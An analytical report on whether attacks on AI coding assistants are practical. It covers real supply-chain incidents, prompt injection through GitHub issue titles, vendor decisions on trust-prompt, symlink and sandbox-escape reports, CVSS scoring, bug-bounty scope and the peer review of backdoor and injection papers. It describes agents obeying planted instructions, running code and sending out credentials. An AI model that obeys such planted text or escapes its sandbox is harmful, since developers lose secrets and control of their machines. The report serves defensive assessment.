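In July 2025, an attacker obtained an access token that had too many permissions and used it to add code to the Amazon Q extension's public repository, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Amazon's next release included the code automatically. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* reports that the code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The code ran when a developer opened the extension, but a syntax error prevented it from calling the agent, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025).

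AWS reported no damage to customers' systems. The incident proves that an attacker could get a malicious instruction into an official release, but nobody learned whether the agent would have followed it. AWS's first notice described only an attempted change to the code, and the company later revised it to say that the extension had shipped with the change.

**Nx, August 2025.** Nx is a set of tools for building software, installed about 6 million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) explains that an attacker put shell commands in the title of a pull request, and an automated check ran them. No AI was involved at this stage. The attacker then stole the project's publishing token and released infected packages, which remained available for four hours.

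The packages collected secrets from developers' machines and published them on GitHub. They also ran any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tools they found, with permission checks turned off, to search for more files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the attack exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

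The assistants contributed little to the attack. About half of the victims had one installed, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and the AI search got data out in under a quarter of cases. The files it found contained fewer than 100 working secrets, while the whole incident exposed more than 2,000. Wiz argues that ordinary code could have done the same more reliably, and suspects that the attackers used AI for its novelty.

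**Cline, February 2026.** Claude automatically sorted new issues on the GitHub page of the coding agent Cline. Anyone with an account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an instruction in an issue's title could therefore make Claude run an attacker's code. That code could tamper with stored files that the nightly release process reused, and could expose the publishing tokens.

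The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and, after getting no useful response, published it on 9 February in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong token when it replaced its credentials. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent.

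That version was available for about eight hours, and developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity estimate in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline reports an unwanted installation but no theft of user data. The attacker probably got in through Claude. Khan found signs of tampering in the release process from 31 January to 3 February, and called the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious route but could not confirm it. In tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code every time.

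The Cline case is the only one of the three in which an attacker may have gained access by deceiving a model, and it is easy to miss in other records. The GitHub census would have excluded the attack because an issue's title is visible. The one-line summary in OSV's public advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) mentions an unauthorized release and a modified installation script, but not AI. Cline had wrongly told Khan on 11 February that all the old tokens were invalid.

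Incident databases can't fill such gaps by themselves because they rely on what others publish. The AI Incident Database, for example, reproduces a security company's account of the Nx attack.

### Whether rarity means an attack is impractical

Few attacks may have been recorded because they don't work well enough to be worth the trouble. Hiding an instruction in an issue takes almost no effort, so if it paid well, attackers would probably do it on the scale of spam. Most of the models in the replay resisted. The Nx attackers got in through an ordinary software flaw, and the people who published malicious skills mostly relied on fake installation steps.

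Another explanation is that attackers take up a method only once there are enough targets. An issue can't hijack an agent if no agent reads it, and few projects may yet have agents that both read strangers' text and hold valuable permissions. The overall attack rate combines these factors:

attacks per item = share of items an agent reads × attacks per item read

If agents read, say, one GitHub item in 1,000 and all the attacks were in those items, the rate of one in 3.3 million would mean one attack for every 3,300 items read. Nakibly and Babo didn't measure how many items agents read, so we can't tell from their overall rate which explanation is right.

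Changes over time provide some evidence. These figures cover new issues and pull requests only:

| Month in 2026 | New items | Hidden notes from projects to their own agents | Attacks, without the 11 identical requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 35 | 4 |
| July | 22.0 million | 84 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 million | 86 | 8 |
| September | 29.4 million | 297 | 4 |

The growth in hidden notes suggests that more projects were using agents, although a few very active projects wrote many of the notes. If attackers respond quickly to new targets, the number of attacks should have grown too, but it shows no clear trend. This is weak evidence against the idea that attacks increase with the number of targets, because four months is short and the monthly counts are too small to rule out even a doubling.

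That idea also needs a limit, because otherwise people can explain away any lack of attacks by claiming that there are still too few targets. Anyone who relies on it should state how common the targets must become and how soon attacks should follow.

Nakibly and Babo argue that prompt injection on GitHub occurs in practice but is not yet widespread. This seems right for instructions hidden in public issues, because the census was designed to find them. The census found few of these instructions, but some of the attackers had studied their targets carefully.

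For other attacks, a lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence. XOXO's renamed variables leave no hidden text for a census to detect and no malicious file for a scanner to flag. Someone writing an incident report would probably call the resulting flaw an ordinary mistake. Poisoned training data could go unnoticed in much the same way. For attacks like these, the assessor has to rely on evidence about the prerequisites.

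Some targets are also too new to have many recorded attacks. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden notes in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could write a similar note, and an agent that doesn't check who wrote it might accept the forgery. The researchers found no attack that copied a project's real notes, but they didn't check whether the projects' software verifies who wrote a note. A maintainer can find out by reading the code, without waiting for an attack.

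## How vendors decide whether an attack counts as a vulnerability

When a vendor receives a report of a new attack, its security staff check whether the attack crosses a trust boundary that the vendor has promised to maintain. They seldom wait to see whether criminals will use it. If the attack crosses such a boundary, they normally treat it as a vulnerability, fix it and often publish an advisory; otherwise they may close the report, even if the attack works every time.

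Whether an attack counts as a vulnerability depends on what the product promises, and that can change. An earlier version of Anthropic's security page for Claude Code said that write operations were "strictly confined to the project scope, creating a clear security boundary". The page now says that in manual mode Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. It calls this boundary "a permission prompt" and warns that a shell command the developer approves can write anywhere the developer's account can. Any edit outside the project would break the earlier promise. Anthropic now promises only to ask the developer first, so a dispute can arise over whether Claude Code asked the right question.

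### What a developer accepts by trusting a folder

Many coding tools ask the developer to trust a folder before working in it. According to Crosley's post about these prompts, Microsoft added one to its editor VS Code in June 2021, after repeated problems with project settings that leaked data. A project's settings can make a tool run commands, so without the prompt, just opening a stranger's project could run the stranger's code.

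Vendors use the prompt to divide responsibility. Until the developer accepts it, the product must treat everything in the folder as hostile. After that, vendors treat the project's settings as approved by the developer and exclude any harm those settings cause from the threat model.

There is a good case for not counting an attack as a vulnerability if it works only after the developer has trusted the project. Someone who trusts a project will probably install its packages and run its tests, which can already do anything the developer's account can do, so blocking one more route may add little protection. The developer also knows where the project came from, which the software usually can't determine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says the average Claude Code user can read shell commands and already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a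 week. Teams also deliberately share settings so that everyone who copies a project gets the same tools, and extra prompts would get in their way.

### Code that ran before anyone had agreed

Vendors can't argue that a developer consented to an attack if it takes effect before the developer has answered the trust prompt. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes such a flaw in Claude Code, which has the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-59536. A project can define MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools, and its settings can approve those servers in advance. Claude Code started the pre-approved servers before the developer had responded to the prompt. In the researchers' demonstration, a calculator program standing in for malware opened on top of the unanswered prompt.

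They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it within three weeks by making the servers wait for approval. They also found that a project's settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the developer's secret access key, to an attacker's server before the developer answered. Anthropic fixed this second flaw in December.

Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes more flaws of this kind. Claude Code ran Git, which tracks a project's history, before showing the prompt, and a project's Git settings can name other programs for Git to start. A very similar flaw had previously affected VS Code and the JetBrains editors. Anthropic first removed one Git command from startup, but others remained, and the full fix came in version 2.0.71 in December 2025. Anthropic lists code that runs before the prompt among the risks it missed. It says the solution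 in each case was to wait until the developer had accepted the prompt before reading the project's settings.

One flaw in the Check Point report fits this rule less well. It involved hooks, which are commands that a project's settings can define and that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested a malicious hook, it ran after they clicked "Yes, proceed". The prompt had mentioned executing files "with your permission", so they expected Claude Code to ask again before running anything. Anthropic published an advisory in August 2025 and fixed the flaw by making the warning clearer. So at that time the company was willing to treat an uninformative prompt as a security problem, even though the developer had accepted it.

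### TrustFall and the informed-consent objection

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that uses the same settings as CVE-2025-59536 but takes effect after the developer accepts the trust prompt. A stranger's project defines an MCP server and approves it in advance. When the developer presses Enter at the prompt, the server starts without any action by the model. It runs with all the developer's privileges and can read files anywhere on the machine.

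Adversa AI found this behaviour in the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Copilot. All four prompts preselected the answer that trusts the folder. Gemini's prompt warned about the project's MCP servers and listed them by name. Cursor's prompt gave a warning but didn't list the servers, and the prompts in Claude Code and Copilot didn't mention them.

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic treats the trust prompt as the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who accepts the prompt consents to all of it. Under that policy, CVE-2025-59536 counted as a vulnerability because code ran before the user accepted the prompt, but TrustFall does not because its code runs only after the user accepts.

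Adversa AI objects that developers can't consent to something Claude Code's prompt doesn't tell them, though it doesn't dispute Anthropic's boundary for what counts as a vulnerability. The prompt asks whether this is a project "you created or one you trust", and says the program will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". An MCP server can reach beyond that folder to read login keys and other projects. Versions before 2.1 warned that a project's MCP file could run code and let the developer trust the folder with MCP turned off, but the later prompt has neither the warning nor that option.

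Adversa AI also objects that Claude Code treats similar risks differently. If a project's settings would turn off permission checks, Claude Code shows a red warning with "No, exit" preselected. If they approve an MCP server, it shows no second warning, although the server can do damage without any action by the model. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them and doesn't show that the other lacks a boundary.

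The strength of the objection depends on why the developer opened the project. A developer about to install its packages and run its tests has already accepted much the same risk, so a better prompt might change nothing. A developer who wants the agent to check whether a stranger's code is safe hasn't accepted that risk, and the keypress itself causes the harm. Anthropic's response to the hooks flaw also supports Adversa AI's position, because Anthropic fixed that flaw with the kind of warning it later removed. Evidence of how developers understand the prompts is still missing. An experiment could show people each of the four prompts and ask what they think they have allowed.

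The consent argument is weakest in automated use. The official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub shows no trust prompt, and Adversa AI demonstrated that an MCP server defined in a proposed change would start as soon as the job ran. Whoever set up the job agreed to run Claude Code, but they couldn't have inspected a change that a stranger would propose later.

Anthropic's current documentation says that a project's MCP servers have their own approval prompt, which some sessions skip.

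### GhostApproval and the wrong file name

TrustFall's prompt is vague, while the prompt in Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, is specific but names the wrong file. The attack uses symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file somewhere else. A program that writes to the link changes the other file. Wiz gave a link the name of a harmless settings file and pointed it at a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can log in to the developer's machine. If the developer asked an agent to set up the project, the project's instructions led the agent to edit the link.

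Wiz tested six assistants, and all of them wrote to the sensitive file:

| Product | What the developer saw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the edit | Fixed |
| Augment | No request for approval | Acknowledged the report, no fix by 8 July |
| Claude Code | An approval prompt with the link's name | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | A proposed change with the link's name | Fixed |
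| Google Antigravity | An approval prompt with the link's name | Fixed |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the edit | Acknowledged the report, no fix by 8 July |

Only three of the six products showed the developer a misleading approval prompt. The other three either made the edit before asking or never asked, so their vendors couldn't argue that the developer had approved it.

Anthropic told Wiz in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Code "falls outside our current threat model". Claude Code had asked the developer to confirm that they trusted the folder, and then to approve an edit inside it. The developer agreed both times, so on this view the mistake was trusting a malicious project.

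Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. A developer who sees a request to edit "project_settings.json" can't judge whether to allow a change to the machine's login keys. In Wiz's test, Claude correctly identified the file in its displayed reasoning as a link to a sensitive configuration file, but the approval prompt left this out. Wiz acknowledges that the question is partly one of design philosophy and doesn't claim to have the definitive answer. It adds that "the majority of vendors" chose to fix the problem, but only three of the six did, and two hadn't publicly taken a position.

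The objection is stronger here than for TrustFall, because even a careful developer would have approved the wrong thing. Anthropic's bug-bounty rules of 7 May 2026 still welcomed reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt for commands, though the company was already working on a broader fix, so the prompt is a separate security boundary even inside a trusted folder. The best remaining argument for the rejection is that a developer who follows a malicious project's setup instructions is likely to be harmed some other way. The attack then adds less risk, but the prompt is still inaccurate.

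In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic warns that a link inside an approved folder could lead outside it. Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, therefore has to find out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may use that location. Anthropic makes a firmer promise for Cowork than for Claude Code, because the user chooses a folder and a virtual machine keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer.

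Claude Code now also warns about links. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards did so before writing to sensitive files, and said that Anthropic had declined to comment on whether the change was related to Wiz's report. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. It also said that "the decline to comment was an autoreply from our triage system", but didn't say that the original rejection was automatic too.

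The two accounts are slightly inconsistent, because Wiz lists 2.1.42 as the affected version of Claude Code, which is later than the version that supposedly introduced the warning. The warning may not have covered Wiz's case at first, or Wiz may have listed the wrong version. Either way, a vendor can reject a report about a problem that it has fixed or is about to fix, so "rejected" in a table of responses doesn't mean the product is still unsafe.

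### DuneSlide and a reversed decision

A vendor may also reject a report because of how the attacker's text reaches the agent. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that the security company Cato Networks found in Cursor. Cursor ran an agent's terminal commands without asking the user, but in a sandbox that limited where they could write. Instructions hidden in a web page or in data from an MCP server could make the agent write outside the project and replace the program that enforced the sandbox. After that, the agent's commands ran without restrictions.

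One flaw was that the agent could choose the folder in which a command ran, and Cursor added that folder to the permitted locations without checking it. The other was that when Cursor couldn't determine where a link led, it treated the link as staying inside the project.

Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026. According to Ravia, Cursor rejected them four days later because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers, including ordinary, legitimate ones. Cato appealed to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws. This account of the rejection comes only from Cato, which sells security products.

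The attacker in DuneSlide only has to put text into a web page or something that a legitimate server returns, such as an entry in a project-tracking tool. Cursor's stated reason would fit a different case, in which the developer had installed a malicious server. More importantly, a sandbox is meant to limit commands that nobody has approved, so an escape means the product has failed to provide the protection it promised, wherever the instructions came from. An assessor who reads a vendor's rejection should check whether it addresses the boundary that failed or only how the attacker reached it.

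### How access becomes a severity score

Once a vendor accepts a flaw, somebody usually gives it a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), version 3.1, produces a number from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or more count as critical. Four of its terms describe what an attacker needs:

- **Attack vector:** whether the attack works over a network or requires local access to the machine.
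- **Attack complexity:** whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.
- **Privileges required:** what kind of account or permission the attacker must already have.
- **User interaction:** whether somebody other than the attacker has to do something.

Each answer has a fixed weight. Take an attack that completely compromises the secrecy, integrity and availability of the affected system. If its scope is unchanged, meaning that the damage stays within the part of the system that one security authority controls, the formula is:

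score = 5.873 + 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

The result is then rounded up to one decimal place. The weight for the attack vector is 0.85 for a network attack and 0.55 for a local one. Low complexity has a weight of 0.77, and needing no privileges has a weight of 0.85. The weight for user interaction is 0.85 if the attack needs none and 0.62 if it needs some.

| Attack with low complexity and no privileges | Before rounding | Score |
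|---|---|---|
| Remote, no user action | 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760 | 9.8 (critical) |
| Remote, user action needed | 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708 | 8.8 (high) |
| Local, user action needed | 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708 | 7.8 (high) |

GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) gives the Claude Code flaw that lets code run early a score of 8.8, because the developer has to start the program in an untrusted folder. The attack vector is debatable, since the CVSS standard lists tricking someone into opening a malicious document as an example of a local attack, and opening a malicious project is quite similar. Scored as a local attack, the flaw would get 7.8.

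The severity rating of the link flaw in Cursor depends on whether the attack needs user action. Wiz and Cato both identify the flaw as CVE-2026-50549, but Wiz describes a developer who clicks "Accept", while Cato describes an attack that needs no click. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the attack requires "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt". The security company Intruder lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8, based on no user action. If the attack required the developer's click, the score would be 8.8 and the rating would drop from critical to high.

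Both descriptions may be accurate, because Cursor could write through a link in more than one way. The entry covers a case where Cursor failed to work out the link's destination and wrote without approval. A scorer who knows that the attack can work without a click has good reason to use the higher figure.

The "benign prompt" in the Cursor flaw is harder to dismiss, because the developer still has to ask the agent for something that leads it to the attacker's text. In CVE-2025-59536, the developer only had to start Claude Code in a folder, which is just as ordinary, but the scorers counted it as user interaction. The two flaws' CVSS 3.1 ratings are otherwise identical, so this choice accounts for the whole difference between 9.8 for Cursor and 8.8 for Claude Code. The newer CVSS 4.0 distinguishes passive from active user interaction, but the inconsistency remains. GitHub rated the Claude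 Code flaw as needing passive interaction (8.7) and the Cursor flaw as needing none (9.3).

Scorers also disagree about privileges. Another Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-26268, let a hijacked agent escape the sandbox by changing a project's Git settings. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-26268 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) shows a rating from GitHub with high privileges required and high attack complexity, which gives a score of 8.0. Intruder shows a rating with low privileges required and low attack complexity, and a score of 9.9. The scoring standard doesn't fit this case well because a stranger who plants an instruction may need no account, while the agent that carries it out has the developer's permissions. A scorer can reasonably base the rating on either the stranger's access or the agent's permissions.

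None of these scores includes the probability that an attack's prerequisites hold. The Claude Code flaw would score 8.8 whether one developer in ten or one in ten thousand opened strangers' projects. Its score also stayed the same after the fix, although most copies update themselves and presumably far fewer machines are now vulnerable.

Other measures cover part of this gap. GCVE also lists an EPSS figure for the flaw, an estimate of the chance that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. On 29 October 2026 it was about 25 per cent, higher than for roughly 98 per cent of known flaws. But the estimate covers attempts against anyone anywhere, so it is little help in judging the risk to one company's developers. A separate field lists the state of exploitation as "none", but that entry dates from the day the flaw became public and doesn't cover anything that happened afterwards.

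### What bug-bounty rules exclude

Many vendors pay outsiders who report flaws, and the rules of these bug-bounty programmes help to show which attacks a vendor counts as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rules of May 2026 exclude problems with what the model says, including jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements, and give a separate address for reporting some of them. The rules don't mention prompt injection by name. They normally exclude attacks that involve an insider, social engineering (deceiving people into helping) or hijacked dependencies. If a developer lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers that the developer's responsibility.

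A prompt injection report can look like a problem with the model or a flaw in the product. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes a researcher who used hidden instructions to make Claude upload a user's private data to the researcher's account. Anthropic first classified this as a model safety issue, but later acknowledged that such data theft was within the scope of its vulnerability reporting programme.

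Google also judges attacks by their effect. When Google launched its AI bug bounty programme in October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope. But heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* reported that Google would reward injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or a connected product. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* described the top category as attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". These reports suggest that Google wouldn't pay someone merely for getting a model to follow a planted instruction, but might pay if doing so caused damage.

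An attack can be practical even if a vendor's programme excludes it. Anthropic's programme doesn't normally reward social engineering, but *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which one of the company's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup work and included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. A similar exclusion could apply to XOXO, the renaming attack, because it assumes a malicious collaborator. Vendors have reasons for such rules that are unrelated to how likely an attack is, such as not wanting outsiders to deceive their staff.

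A vendor may accept a report without publishing an advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* covers attacks on three agents that work on GitHub, including Claude Code Security Review and Gemini CLI Action. The researcher Aonan Guan hid instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments, and the agents carried them out. All three companies paid for the reports but didn't publicize the flaws, so an assessor who searched only for advisories could wrongly conclude that the vendors didn't consider such attacks vulnerabilities.

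## How peer reviewers weigh practicality against technical strength

A conference reviewer decides whether a paper is worth publishing, while a vendor decides whether a product failed to protect users as promised, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same attack and both be right. GhostApproval relied on symbolic links, an ordinary feature of file systems, and three vendors fixed their products because of it. A reviewer might still question what researchers would learn from another symbolic-link attack. Hu and colleagues planted a command backdoor in the pretraining data of models they trained themselves, so no vendor had a flaw to fix. A reviewer could still value the experiment because it showed that a planted command can survive several stages of clean training.

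A paper can deserve publication even if nobody would use its attack. But many papers claim that their attack threatens real developers, and the reviewer has to judge that claim as well.

### What security reviewers look for

Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, interviewed 21 people who had helped to select papers for the leading security conferences. They asked each person which criteria they used:

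| Criterion | Reviewers who named it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 |
| Correctness | 9 |
| A complete evaluation | 7 |
| Good writing | 6 |
| Relevance to the conference | 4 |
| Practicality | 3 |
| Usefulness to other researchers | 3 |
| Impact | 3 |

The other 18 reviewers may still consider practicality, because the interviewers asked an open question instead of offering a list. Some may have had it in mind when they named usefulness or impact. Depending on how much the last three groups overlap, between 3 and 9 people named at least one of those criteria, which is still less than half the number who named novelty.

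When the interviewers asked what gets a paper rejected, the reviewers named 52 "red flags", including a lack of real-world applicability, a missing attack model, exaggerated claims, tests under conditions that favor the method, and no comparison with competing solutions. Authors therefore have a reason to call an attack practical, but reviewers may consider the claim exaggerated if no evidence supports it. One reviewer said that low acceptance rates can lead people to look for reasons to reject a paper.

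The interviews also suggest that acceptance is weak evidence for a threat model. According to the reviewers, decisions are consistent for very good and very bad papers, but partly random for those in between. Authors can resubmit a rejected paper almost unchanged until they get lucky. Suppose a middling paper has a 30 per cent chance at each of four conferences, and the decisions are independent:

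1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

The paper would then have about a 76 per cent chance of appearing at one of them, even if most of its reviewers doubted the attacker's access.

The study is small, and its interviews took place between November 2019 and March 2020, before coding assistants were in wide use. It also covers only security conferences. Reviewers may have different priorities at ICML, the machine-learning conference where INSEC appeared, and at ACL, the language-processing conference where XOXO appeared.

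### A review that asked how an attacker would respond

Searches found no public reviews of INSEC, XOXO or TPIA, though some may exist. INSEC was accepted at ICML in 2025 and XOXO at ACL in 2026, but acceptance doesn't show whether reviewers thought a malicious plug-in or a hostile colleague was realistic.

*CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a related paper whose reviews are online, proposes a defence against indirect prompt injection. A model stores intermediate results as it reads its context, and the defence switches off the small part of these that makes the model treat outside text as instructions. The authors submitted the paper to ACL Rolling Review, which supplies reviews to language-processing conferences. The review form has separate scores for soundness, excitement, reproducibility, datasets and software, as well as an overall score, but none for practicality.

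One reviewer gave the paper 2.5 for both soundness and excitement. The reviewer saw the defence's lack of extra model calls as a practical advantage, but complained that the main text included little about how an attacker might get around it. The authors answered that getting around the defence would be difficult because it doesn't depend on wording that people can see. They pointed to tests with several kinds of malicious instruction, and suggested that an attacker might have to break into the software and alter the defence, which could be outside the scope of machine-learning threats.

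That answer leaves out an attacker with much less access, who runs a copy of the defended model and rewrites the instruction until it works. Tests with several ready-made instructions don't cover this attacker. The reviewer noted that the paper's appendix mentioned attacks adapted to the defence, but the authors didn't use them in their reply. The senior reviewer who summarized the discussion didn't list the question among the main concerns, and rated the paper 3.5, "Borderline Conference". One case can't show how reviewers usually behave, but here a good question about the attacker had little visible effect on the outcome.

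### What authors mean by "practical"

Authors use "practical" for different properties. In the workshop version of the INSEC paper, Jenko and colleagues called the attack "highly practical" because it needed few resources and cost less than $10 to develop. In the ICML abstract, they give the same reasons but say only that they "consider INSEC practical". They also wrote in the workshop abstract that the plug-in demonstrates the attack's "real-world deployment", but changed this to "deployability" in the ICML version, which is more accurate because they never tried the attack on real users. These changes may have had nothing to do with reviewers.

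*A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines* presents a similar attack, described in the abstract as "simple yet practical". The attack also inserts short comments into the text sent to a completion tool, and it assumes that the attacker can send queries but doesn't know how the model works.

"Practical" can mean that an attack is cheap or that it works without the model's parameters. Both make an attack easier, but neither shows that an attacker could get the malicious comment into a developer's request, which INSEC needs a plug-in to do.

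### The case for strong but impractical attacks

One argument for publishing impractical attacks is that they can expose the cause of a weakness. The renaming attack by Yefet and colleagues fooled a model that only suggested names for functions, so an attacker had little to gain from it. But it showed that the model relied on variable names, and XOXO later used renaming to change the code an assistant wrote. Giving the attacker the model's parameters made the weakness easier to find, and other people could then look for it in tools that attackers had more reason to target.

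Strong attacks also test defences. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report that researchers have bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences with attacks tailored to each one. They favour tests that give the attacker full knowledge, partly because of Kerckhoffs's principle. They think academic research should aim mainly at long-term understanding rather than at protecting products immediately.

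Schwinn and colleagues warn that automated attacks on language models are often weaker than human ones, even with access to the model's parameters, so a defence that withstands an automated attack may not have been tested rigorously.

Finally, an attack can become practical when circumstances change or researchers find that it needs less than they thought. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025), for example, tested backdoors in models that summarize code. Earlier studies of backdoors in code models had poisoned at least 0.1 per cent of the training data, and researchers generally thought that much lower rates wouldn't work. The new experiments succeeded with 20 poisoned examples out of 454,451, or 0.004 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed about 454 examples, 23 times as many.

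The attack needs only 20 poisoned examples, so a reviewer would be wrong to reject all such attacks for requiring too much data. But the attacker still has to get those examples into the training set, and a misleading summary is a different harm from insecure code.

It is easy to say that any attack may become practical, so authors who rely on this argument should identify the prerequisite that doesn't hold today and explain what could change that. For example, an attack that needs a model's parameters becomes possible if a vendor switches to an open-weight model. It is harder to name a likely change that would let a stranger alter every request a developer sends.

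### The case against them

The main objection to impractical attacks is that they take effort away from more useful research. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk given while at Google, Carlini assesses attacks on three criteria, which are new ideas, a real system, and a realistic threat model. Most of the examples in the slides have new ideas but fail at least one of the other two criteria. Carlini argues that researchers had become very good at making inputs that fool models, and should now attack real systems.

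Carlini suggests content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets. Someone attacking a real content filter may be limited to a few queries and may not know what model it uses or how it preprocesses images. The usual attack methods don't handle these obstacles, so researchers have to invent new methods. A more realistic test can therefore be more interesting technically, and reviewers don't always have to trade practicality against technical strength.

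Because XOXO uses a realistic setting, Štorek and colleagues had to study how real assistants collect code. If they had assumed an attacker who could write anything directly into the prompt, they could have skipped that work, but readers would have learned less about coding assistants.

Carlini's checklist leaves open how to judge a paper that meets only the criterion for new ideas. One slide about defences reads "I don't care if a defense is robust", followed by "I care that we learn something new." By that standard, an impractical attack is worth publishing if it teaches something new, but the twentieth attack of the same kind probably isn't.

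There is fairly good evidence that research effort is badly distributed. Grosse and colleagues found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than companies allow, and Apruzzese and colleagues found real phishers using simple tricks. But neither study shows that the same researchers would have done more useful work on realistic attacks.

Another objection is that these papers exaggerate risk. Many people will see the success rate in an abstract but never read the threat model, and reviewers can't count on authors to explain what might be wrong with that figure. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for nine common pitfalls, from data collection to evaluation. Every paper had at least one, according to KASTEL's *LLMs in IT Security Research, XAI in Security*, a page by a research group involved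 in the study. The authors had discussed only 15.7 per cent of the pitfalls present in their papers.

These totals combine all nine pitfalls, so they don't show how many papers assumed an unrealistic attacker. They do suggest that a reviewer shouldn't reject a paper merely for having a flaw. If every published paper has at least one flaw, the reviewer needs to ask whether it undermines a specific claim the paper makes.

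### Judging a paper by its purpose

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two cases in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They see at least two valid reasons to research attacks: to study real-world security weaknesses and to improve scientific understanding. They think authors should say which reason applies, and reviewers should judge the paper accordingly.

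Rando and colleagues accept an attack on a loosely defined problem when the aim is real-world security, as long as the possible harm is clear and immediate. When the aim is scientific understanding, they want a narrow, well-defined problem that researchers can measure properly. A scientific paper can assume an unrealistic attacker, but it must then meet a higher standard of measurement.

Authors can abuse this distinction by changing their purpose halfway through a paper. They might open by warning that millions of developers use coding assistants, then justify giving the attacker unlimited access on the grounds that they are only studying how models work. A reviewer should hold them to the purpose in the title and abstract, because those are the parts most people will read.

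The complaint about progress applies only partly to coding assistants. Rando and colleagues argue that problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problem of fooling an image classifier. For example, people disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful. The goal of an attack on a coding agent can be much clearer, and Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection often is clear. In CIPR, the benchmark of poisoned projects, an attack succeeded if a secret reached the attacker's server, so nobody had to judge the wording of an answer. Judging whether code is insecure is harder, because researchers often rely on scanners or other models that make mistakes.

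Their other difficulties do apply. An attacker can write almost anything in a comment or a web page, so one failed attack is weak evidence that the next will fail. Vendors also change their products without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Rando and colleagues admit that newer models seem harder to attack on average, but maintain that there has been little progress against the worst attacks. The difference between average and worst cases matters to reviewers too, because one successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, while a claim about how often attacks succeed needs a fair sample of tasks and targets.

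The subtitle is stronger than the paper's argument. According to the abstract, another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", and an earlier version of the paper was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

### Simple tests and the reality gap

Schwinn and colleagues go further in recommending narrow problems. Researchers who study harmful answers usually have to collect varied requests, optimize an attack and use another model to judge the results. Each step can distort them, so the authors suggest simpler goals. For instance, researchers could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden input, then measure how well an attack finds that input. They would know in advance that a successful attack exists, and nobody would need to judge whether the answer was harmful.

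A comparable test for code might measure whether a comment makes a model choose a specific outdated encryption function, which a short program could check. This would be a good way to compare two search methods, but it would not show whether an assistant reads the comment.

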